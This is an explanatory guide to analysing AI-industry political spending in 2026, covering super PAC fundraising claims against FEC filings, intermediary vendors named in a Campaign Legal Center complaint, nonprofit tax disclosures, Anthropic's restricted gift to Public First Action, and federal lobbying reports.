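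CNBC was more careful, writing in July that the two networks had raised more than $200 million "according to fundraising totals provided by groups." But the sum appears to combine Leading the Future's $125 million from the end of 2025 with Public First Action's $80 million from the end of June. Using Leading the Future's April figure would have given about $220 million.

Koltai's article for the investigative outlet Bellingcat cites FEC filings for its figure of $125 million in funding for Leading the Future's network. Tech Influence Watch, the tracker run by Citation Needed, lists $75.1 million for the lead committee. White explains in *About* that most of the tracker's data comes directly from the FEC.

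The filings support the tracker. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows a slightly higher figure, $75.54 million, because it includes bank interest. Koltai's figure is for the whole network, but outside donors to the affiliates add only $750,000. (The tracker does have errors of its own. It lists the network's remaining cash as $0, while Bot Mutiny gives $34 million from the October filings.)

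Koltai may have repeated the announcement, or may have used a total from FEC filings that counts some contributions twice, which would explain the reference to the FEC. Adding up every donor line in Leading the Future's reports counts Andreessen Horowitz's $50 million twice and, with interest, gives $125.54 million. A website under the name Guardrails Alliance gives the committee's total as $125.5 million and uses FEC data elsewhere on the same page. The match is close enough to suggest that whoever built the page made this mistake.

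Checking the announcement this way will seem to confirm it, but the filings do not show $125 million when read correctly. It is still unclear how Koltai's figure was derived.

### Why a group might want a large number, or a small one

Public First Action publicizes its fundraising to reassure candidates who fear attack advertisements. In the June announcement, Carson said that every dollar sends the message that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards." Leading the Future's stated reason is also to help its allies. Its leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, said in January that candidates who understood the stakes could expect the group "to help elevate that message."

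Sledge describes the model that Leading the Future copied from Fairshake as building a massive war chest, punishing candidates who oppose the industry and giving to those who might support it. It is reasonable to infer that a candidate who believes the group has the money may back down before it spends anything. If so, an announced total can help deter opposition even when part of the money never arrives.

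A large announced total can also help the other side raise money. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi he started giving to candidates open to AI regulation after he saw Leading the Future's early fundraising and campaigning. He didn't want fear of a "very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity" to keep politicians silent. Safety-aligned groups may therefore gain from quoting their rival's highest total when they ask for donations, though none has given that as a reason for quoting it.

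By the autumn, Leading the Future may have had reasons to prefer a smaller figure. Yildirim reports that more than 100 Democratic campaign staffers signed a letter in September urging party leaders to reject the group's money. But the group doesn't seem to have lowered its public total after Brockman's change of mind, and it declined to comment to the *Times*. It may have wanted to keep the larger number, or just to avoid drawing attention to a lost donor.

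### How to word these figures

A sentence about an announced total should say who announced it, when, and which groups it covers. "Reported" is best kept for money in a filing, and "received" for money with a payment date. If a filed figure exists for the same date, it belongs beside the announced one:

- Leading the Future said in January 2026 that it and its affiliates, including nonprofits, had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Its super PACs reported $50.85 million from outside donors for the same period.
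- Public First Action said at the end of June 2026 that it had raised more than $80 million. No public filing confirms the total.

Comparing one network's announced total with the other's filings is not valid, and it can make either network look larger. Public First Action's announced $80 million is more than the $75.85 million in Leading the Future's filings, but Leading the Future's announced $140 million is more than six times the $22 million in Public First's filings.

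## Finding out who was paid

An FEC filing can show how much a committee spent without showing who did the work. Federal law requires committees to report the name and address of anyone they pay more than $200 in a calendar year, with the date, amount and purpose of each payment. But if a committee hires an intermediary, its filing may name only that company and leave out the pollsters, producers and media buyers the company pays.

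When a filing names payees, outsiders can ask them about the reported spending. In a case outside AI politics, the super PAC Americans for Progressive Action USA reported more than $2.5 million in advertising and related costs across half a dozen Senate races. According to a news report quoted on Election Law Blog, the advertisements didn't exist. Six ad makers and platforms listed in the filings said they had never heard of the group.

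Vendor names also help analysts check prices. Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic affiliate, reported paying $266,025 for polling on January 29, 2026. If the filing listed the pollster, an analyst could look up what other committees paid the same firm and judge whether the money bought one poll or several. Vendor names can also point to possible coordination, since a consultant who works for both a candidate and a super PAC could pass the campaign's private plans to the super PAC.

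### Two companies registered on the same day

Think Big's filing listed the payment under Lantern Production Consultants LLC and did not name a pollster. Lantern is one of two companies that Campaign Legal Center focused on in its May 5, 2026 complaint to the FEC. American Mission, the Republican affiliate, used the other company, Summit Ridge Media Group LLC, in the same way. Together, the two companies received about $10.65 million.

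| | American Mission | Think Big |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $4,366,188 | $6,715,802 |
| Independent expenditures | $4,123,003 | $4,988,061 |
| Main payee | Summit Ridge Media Group LLC | Lantern Production Consultants LLC |
| Paid to that company | $4,152,882 | $6,499,447 |
| Share of total spending | 95.1% | 96.8% |
| Company's address | Mail center in Reno, Nevada | Mail center in Sparks, Nevada |
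| Company's other known clients | American Mission Florida | None |

Both companies registered in Delaware on October 30, 2025, about two weeks after Think Big registered with the FEC. Campaign Legal Center found no website for either and no other federal committee that had paid them. American Mission Florida, the state committee that Leading the Future funds, paid only Summit Ridge and a bank, so Summit Ridge's income from the network was higher than the federal figure.

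The complaint lists every payment. Lantern was paid for polling, research, direct mail, text messages, cable and print advertising, and several kinds of consulting. Campaign Legal Center argues that a single vendor doesn't typically provide all of these, especially one only weeks old. The amounts offer some support for this. Many are $25 above a round number, such as $20,025 to Lantern for strategy consulting and $354,025 to Summit Ridge for media, and Lantern once received $25 as a payment processing fee. Both companies may have been passing on other firms' bills with a bank charge added, but the entries alone can't confirm it.

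Other entries are hard to interpret without the invoices. On February 13, Think Big reported four payments of $555,568 each for digital advertising. These could be four separate purchases or one bill split equally among four candidates.

Some of the complaint's figures need care. The 94.4 percent share it gives for American Mission counts only payments for advertisements. Its spending totals combine operating costs through March with advertisements reported through late April, so the shares could change once later reports are included. It also says donors had put more than $125 million into the network, but its donor list counts Andreessen Horowitz's $50 million twice. None of this undermines the main finding, because the committees themselves reported the payments to the two companies.

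The practice continued after the complaint. In late October, Sledge reported that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's summary. Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge's request for comment. The affiliates' spending totals should already include most or all of this money, so adding the $30 million to them would count it twice.

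The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against Leading the Future, claims that the lead committee also hides its consultants behind Prusik Partners LLC, but gives no amount.

### When a committee must name its vendor's suppliers

Committees don't have to list everyone their vendors hire. In 1983, the FEC told Walter Mondale's presidential campaign that it did not need to itemize its media firm's payments to other businesses, known as subvendors. The FEC reached this conclusion because the firm was separate from the campaign and shared no staff with it, the two had negotiated at arm's length, and the firm expected to have other clients.

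Campaign Legal Center argues that Lantern and Summit Ridge fail this test because they appear to exist only to serve Leading the Future's network. If so, they are extensions of the super PACs, which must then report the vendors that did the work.

The complaint cites several cases in which the FEC enforced this rule:

- **Steve Stockman, 1998.** His congressional campaign paid vendors through a company called Political Won Stop. One of the company's two principals held a position in the campaign, and the company worked from the campaign's headquarters.
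- **Woody Jenkins, 2002.** This Senate candidate admitted paying a phone-bank company through his media firm to hide the connection. The phone-bank company had ties to the white supremacist David Duke.
- **Michele Bachmann, 2017.** Her presidential campaign used one of its vendors to conceal payments to an Iowa state senator who supported her.

In each case, the FEC knew who ran the intermediary or who ultimately received the money. Campaign Legal Center doesn't have evidence of either here. It acknowledges that public records don't show whether Lantern or Summit Ridge has its own officers or employees, and it doesn't identify any of the hidden vendors. Its evidence against Lead Left PAC is stronger on this point. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* says that Lead Left's treasurer incorporated one of the two companies the super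 PAC paid.

The best defense of the practice is that Lantern and Summit Ridge are general contractors. A committee may hire one firm to run its advertising and let that firm choose the specialists, and under the 1983 opinion the committee doesn't have to name them in its reports. It is also legal for a contractor to be new, use a rented mailbox and start with a single client. The two super PACs deny wrongdoing and say they comply with campaign finance law, according to the abstract of Birnbaum (2026), *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*.

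This defense has some support within the FEC. Campaign Legal Center (2022) alleged that Donald Trump's 2020 committees had hidden more than $750 million in payments by routing them through two firms affiliated with his campaign. Three commissioners voted to dismiss the case, partly because they thought a committee had to name a subvendor only when its direct payee was "merely a conduit" for someone else. By that standard, a company that itself selected and managed its subcontractors could keep their names private even if it had only one client. Campaign Legal Center considers this reading of the law wrong and sued over the dismissal. The litigation was ongoing in May 2026.

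The shared registration date and lack of outside clients make it likely that people in the network helped set up both companies. It is much less clear whether the companies did any work of their own. Contracts and bank records could settle that, but probably only investigators can obtain them.

Campaign Legal Center suggests that the real vendors may have wanted to avoid scrutiny for working with opponents of AI regulation, or pressure from politicians for working with both parties. That would explain why someone wanted to hide their names, but it doesn't show that the arrangement was illegal.

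### Why the FEC has not ruled

Campaign Legal Center's complaint remains undecided seven months after it was filed, because the FEC has lacked a quorum that whole time. The FEC needs at least four commissioners to approve enforcement actions and has only two, both Democrats, according to *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026). It has not been able to meet for more than a year and a half. Committees still file reports that the public can read, but the commissioners cannot open an investigation.

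On December 1, 2026, a Senate committee advanced two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, who would restore the quorum if the full Senate confirms them. Enforcement takes four votes, so a four-member commission would have to be unanimous. The FEC has a backlog of more than 300 cases, nearly a third of them close to the five-year statute of limitations. Think Big and American Mission first paid the two companies in December 2025, so the earliest payments won't reach that limit until late 2030.

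A ruling could take a long time even when the FEC had a quorum. When Campaign Legal Center first sued over the Trump case in March 2022, it had been waiting more than 600 days for a ruling, according to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2022).

### Looking for vendors in advertising records

Analysts can look for some of the missing names in records of political advertising sales, which the Federal Communications Commission requires television and radio stations to post online. Similar rules cover cable and satellite systems. The records show who bought the time, when the advertisements were scheduled and what they cost. The contracts often name the agency that placed the order. If a contract for an American Mission advertisement names an agency other than Summit Ridge, that agency is probably one of the hidden subvendors.

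These files don't identify pollsters or mail houses, or cover online advertising, which made up most of Think Big's early campaign. Analysts can look up online advertisements in Google's Ads Transparency Center and Meta's Ad Library. Both show each advertisement, its advertiser, the dates it ran, and ranges for its cost and audience. They generally name the committee rather than its agency, so analysts can use them to confirm that an advertisement ran, but not who Lantern hired to make or place it.

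The archives can still expose conduct that the filings leave out. Campaign Legal Center used Google's archive to identify advertising by Our American Century, a super PAC that supported Trump. *CLC Complaint to FEC Against Our American Century* alleges that the super PAC ran a complete Trump campaign advertisement on Google's platforms, which would be an illegal contribution to the campaign.

An agency's own website sometimes reveals the connection. Columbia Journalism Review describes how researchers linked the Morning Mirror, a partisan local news site, to the dark-money group Forward Majority. They combined data from Meta's archive with the site's metadata, memos on a super PAC's website, and public pages on the client portal of an advertising agency the group used.

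### What Bellingcat's study measured

In an article for Bellingcat, Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns for or against midterm candidates. The examples come from Google's archive, which Koltai filtered for political videos shown in the United States between January 1 and October 23, 2026. Searching under each super PAC's name let Koltai compare messages from committees with the same funder.

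The study found that both networks tailored their advertisements to each party's voters. Think Big praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, for fighting "against MAGA," while American Mission called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior." Among the safety-aligned committees, Defending Our Values supported Republican Carlos De La Cruz in Texas, and Jobs and Democracy supported Democrat Colin Allred. None of these four advertisements mentioned AI. Searching by committee is therefore more reliable than searching for the keyword "artificial intelligence," which would miss much of the networks' advertising.

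The number of campaigns is a poor measure of how much the networks spent, because one video might cost a few hundred dollars to run and another several hundred thousand. The sample of Google videos also leaves out television, mail, text messages and other companies' platforms, and ends 11 days before the election. The Tech Oversight Project aims for a broader collection in the advertising library of *Elections 2026* (2026), but warns that it cannot catalog every digital advertisement.

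### What price ranges can establish

The archives give a spending range for each advertisement, so analysts can add up the ranges to get a minimum and maximum for a whole campaign. If a committee ran 100 advertisements that each cost between $10,000 and $15,000, it spent between $1 million and $1.5 million to run them. These totals are precise enough to distinguish a major campaign from a token one, or to see which candidates a network favored on that platform. They don't show what the producers charged or whether an intermediary such as Lantern kept a commission.

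Comparing the ranges with FEC filings can narrow the possibilities. Between December 10, 2025 and March 16, 2026, Think Big reported about $3.6 million in independent expenditures through Lantern that it described as purely digital. Suppose the archives showed that running those advertisements cost at most $2.5 million. The remaining $1.1 million or more could have paid for production, fees or advertisements on streaming services outside the archives, and an analyst couldn't tell which.

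A minimum in the archives well above $3.6 million would be more revealing, because it could mean that the committee failed to report some of its spending. An analyst would first need to check that the dates match and that the committee hadn't reported some of the cost under another label. In January, for example, Think Big paid Lantern $326,002 for a mix of cable, digital and print advertising.

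## Estimating the money of nonprofits that do not name their donors

In August 2026, Build American AI claimed to have about $50 million in cash (Axios, *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*, 2026). Public First Action had claimed roughly the same amount in April. Neither nonprofit has to name its donors, but analysts can put bounds on how much each has raised or spent by combining its tax returns with the filings of the committees it pays and the statements of donors who identify themselves.

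### What a 501(c)(4) must disclose, and when

A 501(c)(4) files an annual return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The return shows its revenue, spending and assets, and names its officers, best-paid contractors and the recipients of larger grants. An attachment, Schedule C, covers political and lobbying activity. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025) explains that the public can see Schedule C but generally not the identities of the donors on another attachment, Schedule B. The public copy of Schedule B may still show the size of each large gift.

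A group that uses the calendar year must file its annual return by May 15 of the following year but can get an automatic six-month extension, according to the IRS's *Annual exempt organization return*. Both nonprofits started in 2025. If they use the calendar year, their first returns were due by mid-November 2026 at the latest and cover only their first few months. Their 2026 returns may not appear until November 2027, a year after the midterms.

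Election spending becomes public sooner, through FEC reports. A nonprofit that makes independent expenditures itself must also name anyone who gave it more than $200 to influence federal elections, but donors who give for its general work stay anonymous.

### How much can go to elections

The tax code requires a 501(c)(4) to operate "exclusively" for social welfare. A 1959 regulation, reprinted in the Federal Register (2013), interprets this to mean "primarily engaged" in promoting the common good. The IRS lets a group make lobbying its main activity, but not campaigning for or against candidates. The regulation doesn't contain the 50 percent limit that lawyers usually apply, and the Congressional Research Service's *501(c)(4)s and Campaign Activity* notes that critics have faulted the IRS for not explaining how to measure campaign activity.

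A nonprofit can therefore spend all its money on issue ads about AI legislation without disclosing any of it in an election report, as long as the ads stay within the rules on wording and timing. Both AI nonprofits run such ads.

Analysts can also use the limit to estimate spending they can't see. If a nonprofit gives $10 million to super PACs and keeps its election work below half of its spending, it must spend more than $10 million on other things in the same tax year. This estimate is weaker evidence than a filing, because the group may interpret the limit differently or exceed it.

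### Reconstructing a nonprofit from old tax returns

Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* shows how much an analyst can learn once a nonprofit's tax returns are available. Transformer investigated the Digital First Project, a technology advocacy group whose executive director, Nathan Leamer, now runs Build American AI, and found that the group didn't legally exist. Leamer said it was a project within American Resolve, a 501(c)(4) that Stephen DeMaura set up in 2022 while he was a vice president at the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory. Transformer then found American Resolve's returns in Nonprofit Explorer, ProPublica's online database.

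| American Resolve | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $505,000 | $547,000 |
| Spending | $266,405 | $399,473 |
| Paid to Targeted Victory | $200,405 | $344,038 |
| Targeted Victory's share of spending | 75% | 86% |

Over the two years, 82 percent of American Resolve's spending went to the firm where its founder had worked. The 2022 return listed no payroll, which suggests that contractors did most of the work. It also listed a $20,000 grant to the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an advocacy group where Leamer was a board member and DeMaura was an officer.

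Transformer also compared the nonprofit's officers with the firm's staff. American Resolve's current head, Tad Rupp, is a partner at Targeted Victory. The nonprofit's secretary, Jill Barclay, used to be a managing director at the firm and is now president of Build American AI.

The returns did not show who supplied the $1.05 million in revenue. Transformer noted that Meta had reportedly hired Targeted Victory in 2022 to turn public opinion against TikTok, and that the Digital First Project ran advertisements against TikTok in early 2023. This makes it reasonable to suspect, but does not show, that Meta paid for the advertisements. The 2024 return was less useful because it gave total spending of $157,500 without a breakdown.

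Leamer did not provide a list of donors. He responded that Transformer's own funders, including Open Philanthropy, were on an ideological crusade against American leadership in AI. Readers may want to consider who funds Transformer when judging the article's argument, but they can check its figures against the tax returns.

Analysts can use the same method on Build American AI's returns. They could start with payments to Targeted Victory, because its co-founder, Zac Moffatt, also co-leads Leading the Future. Analysts don't always have to wait for a tax return to identify a nonprofit's officers, since Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* found Barclay's role in company filings.

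### Public First Action's gifts to its super PACs

Public First Action's best-documented spending is the money it gives to its super PACs. According to FEC filings that Koltai reviewed in early November 2026, it had given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values and $1 million to the Public First super PAC. The total of $24.3 million is a lower bound on the nonprofit's spending because it excludes salaries, polling, issue advertising, grants to other groups and any gifts after October 14, when the latest periodic reports then available ended.

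The sum should exclude the $4.3 million that the Public First super PAC then passed to the other two committees, because those were transfers between super PACs. Including them would raise the sum to $28.6 million.

A tracker with incomplete receipts can give a much lower figure. Citation Needed lists only $8.55 million in gifts from Public First Action, the latest from April 16. Its entries through March add up to $5.55 million. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*, which is based on first-quarter filings, reports a matching "at least $5.5m".

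The tracker is missing receipts, since it lists $23.3 million in independent expenditures by the three super PACs but only $12.9 million raised. About $4.3 million of that came from donors other than Public First Action. If no other large donor is missing and the committees didn't take on large debts, Public First Action must have supplied at least $19 million. This calculation is useful when a committee's rapid reports are more current than its periodic ones.

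The tax limit suggests that Public First Action will spend considerably more than $24.3 million in total. It made nearly all the gifts in 2026. If its tax year is the calendar year and it keeps election work below half of its spending, it must spend at least another $24.3 million on other activities by the end of December, for a total of nearly $49 million.

### Whether Anthropic's restriction matters

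Anthropic has given Public First Action $40 million, in two equal gifts. Anthropic (2026) announced the first on February 12 without mentioning any restriction on its use. In April, the company told Transformer that the money could not be used to influence federal elections, but only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by federal contractors. When Anthropic announced the second gift on July 21, it described both as restricted to public education and policy work and extended the election restriction to state and local candidates. The wording allows lobbying and issue advertising, and it doesn't mention ballot measures.

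The contractor ban gives Anthropic a legal reason for the restriction. The Defense Department awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole* described how a contractor could give anonymously to a 501(c)(4), which could then fund a super PAC. Craig Holman, who works on campaign finance at the advocacy group Public Citizen, said that earmarking such a gift for the super PAC would still break the law, but that the FEC rarely acts on indirect violations.

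Money is interchangeable, so a restricted gift can increase election spending even if the recipient obeys its terms. Suppose a nonprofit has $60 million from other donors and plans to spend $35 million on public education and $25 million on elections. If it then receives $20 million that it may spend only on education, it could use the gift for education work it had already planned and move some of the other donors' money to elections.

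The gift would also raise the tax limit on the nonprofit's election spending. If the cap is half of total spending, the nonprofit could originally have spent up to $30 million on elections. With a total budget of $80 million, it could spend up to $40 million, $15 million more than it had planned.

The dates of Public First Action's early payments are consistent with this kind of shift. The tracker shows only $50,000 going to its super PACs before Anthropic announced the first gift, and $5.5 million in the 12 days afterward. But the network supported candidates in Texas and North Carolina, which both held primaries on March 3, so it may have needed to fund its super PACs in February anyway.

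Transformer argues that the gift also helped Public First Action regardless of how the group spent it. For two months, news outlets assumed that Anthropic was paying for the network's election campaigns. That assumption made the network look like a credible rival to Leading the Future and may have attracted other donors.

But a restricted gift can free up only money the recipient would otherwise have spent on the same work. If Public First Action had planned little public education before February, most of Anthropic's money would have paid for new activity. Transformer concludes that the terms severely limit how the network can use the money against Leading the Future.

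Public First Action also appears to have had enough money from donors other than Anthropic to fund its super PACs. About $60 million of the $80 million it said it had raised by the end of June came from these donors, more than twice what it had given to the super PACs by the autumn. Most of these donors are unknown, although Brad Carson told CNBC that they include employees of OpenAI and Google.

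The second gift probably had little effect on the 2026 elections. The network had already spent about $20 million on races by the end of June, and the tracker's later total is only $23.3 million. Unless Anthropic had promised the money in advance, the gift came too late to free up funds for most of that spending. The first gift may have had more effect, but how much depends on what Public First Action would have done without it.

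Different records would show whether the group obeyed the restriction and whether the gifts freed up other money:

- **Compliance.** The gift agreements and the nonprofit's accounts would show what Anthropic's money paid for. Form 990 offers a rougher test. If the election spending on Schedule C exceeds all the money received from other donors, the group must have used some of Anthropic's money or borrowed. The balance sheet may also show how much restricted money remains.
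- **Effect on other money.** A budget from before February 2026 would show how much public education the group had already planned. If education spending later rose by the full amount of the gifts, they probably freed up little or nothing for elections.

Until those records are available, it makes sense to count the $40 million as spending on AI policy but not as election spending. Campaign Legal Center instead includes Anthropic among donors whose gifts it describes as an open effort to elect candidates. That description fits the claim that the gifts indirectly affected elections, but it conflicts with their stated terms.

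### What is known about Build American AI

Build American AI is harder to measure because most of its known spending is on issue advertising. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported at the group's launch that it would spend at least $10 million on advertising by the spring, citing a person familiar with the plans. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* later described a $10 million campaign for a federal law that would override state laws. Both articles probably describe the same campaign, so the two sums should not be added.

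Leading the Future gave the nonprofit $500,000 in 2025 and reported no further gift to it through March 2026. If the campaign really cost $10 million, other donors must have paid for most of it.

The public advertising archives cover a small part of the group's spending. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* used Google and Meta data to estimate that the group had spent $500,000 to $600,000 by early March on advertisements asking people to sign up as supporters. That is roughly a dollar for each of the 500,000 supporters it claimed. The group said these supporters were not donating, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters* (2026), so the size of the list can't be used to estimate its income.

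The archives can also miss whole campaigns. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) cites a WIRED investigation that found the group had used vendors to recruit social media influencers. The influencers posted the messages on their own accounts, so the payments may not appear in any advertising archive.

If Build American AI's claim of $50 million in cash was accurate, at least $41 million of it came from outside Leading the Future. Leading the Future had paid out roughly $52 million by early November, and $43 million of that went to its two main affiliates and its Florida committee, so it can have given Build American AI at most $9 million.

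Statements conflict about who those donors are. In May 2026, Leamer told Transformer that he was "funded by four separate entities" and that OpenAI was one of them. Leading the Future responded that neither it nor any affiliated group had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI denied giving to Build American AI and said that Greg and Anna Brockman had not given to it either. In the same exchange with Transformer, Leamer also described Leading the Future as the source of his group's funding, so he may have been counting the super PAC's backers as his own. If the tax return shows the size of each large gift, it could help test whether a few donors supplied most of the money.

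Build American AI may also have begun funding election advertising. In August it announced a super PAC, Building the Future, which later supported a Senate candidate. In the spring, Transformer had criticized Public First Action as the only AI nonprofit sending money from anonymous donors to super PACs. If Building the Future's filings list Build American AI as a donor, Public First Action will no longer be the only one, and the gifts will count toward the lower bound on Build American AI's spending.

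### Calculating a floor, a ceiling and an unknown

The same procedure works for either nonprofit:

1. Choose a closing date and decide whether to measure money raised or money spent.
2. For the floor, add the amounts that donors, recipients or advertising archives have disclosed. Use the low end of any range, and leave out payments that would count the same money twice.
3. For the ceiling, take the group's highest announced total and add any gifts disclosed since. If the measure is spending, subtract the cash the group still held. Label the result as the group's claim.
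4. Subtract the floor from the ceiling and publish the difference as unknown.
5. Replace the estimates when the tax return for that period appears.

For money raised, the calculation gives these results:

| | Public First Action, through October 2026 | Build American AI, through August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | $64.3 million: $40 million from Anthropic and $24.3 million passed to super PACs | $0.5 million, from Leading the Future |
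| Ceiling | About $100 million: $80 million announced in June and Anthropic's $20 million in July | None, because the group has not announced a total |
| Unknown | About $36 million | Nearly everything, though its statements imply about $60 million or more |

The floor for Public First Action is based on the assumption that the group obeyed Anthropic's restriction and that the $24.3 million therefore came from other donors. The ceiling could be too low because it leaves out anything other donors gave after June. It could also be too high if the $80 million already included a promise of Anthropic's second gift, in which case the ceiling would fall to $80 million and the unknown amount to about $16 million.

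The $60 million figure for Build American AI adds the reported $10 million cost of its campaign to the cash it claims to have. Its floor is far lower than Public First Action's, mainly because its donors have not identified themselves and issue advertising leaves few public records. The two floors therefore can't show which nonprofit has more money.

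## Reading federal lobbying reports

Federal lobbying reports appear much sooner than nonprofits' tax returns. Figures for the summer of 2026 were public by late October. But the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) defines lobbying narrowly, and each report's total is a rounded estimate.

### Who must register

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), written by the congressional officials who receive the reports, explains the rules. A paid employee or consultant counts as a lobbyist for a client if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying over any three-month period. A lobbying contact is a conversation, letter or email that tries to influence a covered official on the client's behalf. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the president, White House staff and many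 political appointees, but generally not senior career civil servants. Research and planning for a contact count toward the 20 percent.

Registration also depends on the amount of money involved. Since January 2025, a lobbying firm must register for a client if it expects more than $3,500 in lobbying income from that client in a quarter. An organization with its own lobbyists must register if it expects to spend more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. Each has 45 days to register.

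Inside Political Law (2025), a legal blog, notes that the money thresholds are low while the test for being a lobbyist is relatively high. The time test is therefore easier to stay under. The House guidance describes a law firm with two lawyers working for one client. One contacts officials but spends 15 percent of her time for the client on lobbying. The other spends 25 percent but never contacts officials. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm doesn't have to register, even if the client pays it far more than $3,500.

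### What the quarterly report contains

The quarterly report, Form LD-2, is due 20 days after the quarter ends. A lobbying firm files a separate report for each client, while an organization with its own lobbyists files one about itself. Each report lists general issue areas by three-letter code, the specific issues and bills, the chambers of Congress and agencies contacted, and the lobbyists who worked on each area. The public should be able to tell from the report what the client cared about, so a bill number alone isn't enough.

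Filers round amounts of $5,000 or more to the nearest $10,000, and for smaller amounts they tick a box instead of giving a figure. Rounding makes little difference to a company that spends millions, but it can distort small fees. In one of the guidance's examples, a firm that earns $5,700 reports $10,000.

An organization reports a good-faith estimate of its lobbying expenses. The estimate should include salaries, overhead, fees to outside lobbying firms and the share of any trade association dues that pays for lobbying. It should also include lobbying work by employees who don't qualify as lobbyists. If a chief executive flies to Washington to lobby a covered official, the total should include the plane ticket and part of the executive's salary.

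A company can choose between two accounting methods, which it marks on the form:

| | Method A | Method C |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of lobbying | LDA | Section 162(e) of the tax code |
| Campaigns asking the public to contact officials | Left out | Included |
| State lobbying | Left out | Included |
| Executive branch officials covered | More | Fewer |

Method B is a similar option for charities. A company that chooses the tax definition must use it for the whole calendar year and can't subtract its state or grassroots spending. If a company's total jumps between December and January, the company may have changed methods.

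The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, checks how well filers comply. GAO's *2024 Lobbying Disclosure* (2025) found that most filers could document the key elements of their reports, and estimated that 97 percent of new registrants had filed their first quarterly report as required. These findings cover only those who registered, so they don't measure how many others should have registered.

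### The contributions report

Registered organizations and each of their listed lobbyists also file Form LD-203 twice a year, by July 30 and January 30. It lists contributions totaling $200 or more to a federal candidate, a party committee or a leadership PAC (a committee that a politician uses to support other candidates). It also lists payments to presidential inaugural committees and library foundations, and the cost of events that honor federal officials.

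Most of the campaign gifts also appear in FEC filings, so adding LD-203 totals to FEC totals counts those gifts twice. The form is more useful for payments missing from FEC filings, such as a donation to a charity that a member of Congress chose. The guidance doesn't list super PACs among the recipients that filers must report, so an AI company's gift to one would normally appear only in the FEC's records.

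### What the reports leave out

Public relations spending is the largest likely omission. The guidance describes a company that wants a road built and hires one firm to help write its lobbying plan and another to place advertisements urging citizens to contact their representatives. Under Method A, the company reports the cost of the plan but not of the advertising space. Build American AI's reported $10 million campaign for a federal AI law could therefore be almost entirely absent from LDA reports.

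Lobbying reports only partly cover advisers who stay below the 20 percent threshold. If they work for a company that has registered, the company doesn't name them but should include the cost of their lobbying work. If neither the adviser's firm nor the client has to register, both the names and the money are missing. A former official who advises an AI company on strategy without contacting anyone in government could fall into this group.

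A Method A total excludes state lobbying unless staff also prepared the material for federal use. Coalitions can also obscure who is paying. When a coalition hires lobbyists, the coalition is the client. It must name a member only if that member contributes more than $5,000 in a quarter and helps direct the lobbying, so members that only pay dues can remain unnamed.

### Company totals for 2026

Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) gives second-quarter figures for the main AI companies. The first-quarter figures below also come from Issue One, as listed by Tech Oversight.

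| Company | January–March | April–June | First half, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $6.0 million | $13.1 million |
| Alphabet | $4.1 million | $5.3 million | $9.4 million |
| Microsoft | $2.6 million | $3.0 million | $5.6 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $1.97 million | $3.5 million |
| OpenAI | $1.0 million | $1.2 million | $2.2 million |
| Nvidia | $1.3 million | $1.25 million | $2.6 million |

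Anthropic spent more on lobbying in these six months than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* that OpenAI's second-quarter total was almost 18 percent higher than its first. Stan's headline is true of Anthropic alone and of the two companies together, but OpenAI alone spent $50,000 less than Nvidia.

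The Project On Government Oversight counted roughly $7.5 million in third-quarter lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, 22 percent more than in the second quarter. Gold reported $5.9 million for Meta, about the same as its second-quarter total.

Issue One's total of $20 million for the first quarter covers 11 companies and their trade associations. About $3.9 million of it came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia. The list includes Snap and TikTok's owner ByteDance, which are better known for social media, but leaves out Amazon. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) ranked Amazon second among technology companies in the third quarter of 2025, at $4.4 million. The $20 million therefore doesn't cover the whole industry, and it isn't limited to AI.

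Even a careful analysis can misstate the dates a figure covers. The subheading of Issue One's July article gives $41.8 million as the amount for April through June, while the text correctly gives it as the amount for January through June. The amount also changed within a day. Issue One's press release *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington* (2026) still gives $41 million, because a report for $740,000 from TikTok's American joint venture became available only after the first count.

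Issue One also counted 324 lobbyists for the six companies in the table during the second quarter, up from 307 in the first. The count includes lobbyists at outside firms, 31 of whom worked for at least two of the six companies, so it is not a count of full-time staff. Anthropic's own report for the quarter lists only seven people.

### Counting the same fee twice

Adding up every search result for a company in the LDA database usually overstates its lobbying spending. The results include the company's own report and a report from each outside firm it hired, but the company's reported expenses should already include those firms' fees.

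An article on the website of the lobbying firm Mehlman Consulting gives outside spending for the first quarter of 2026. The companies' own totals come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

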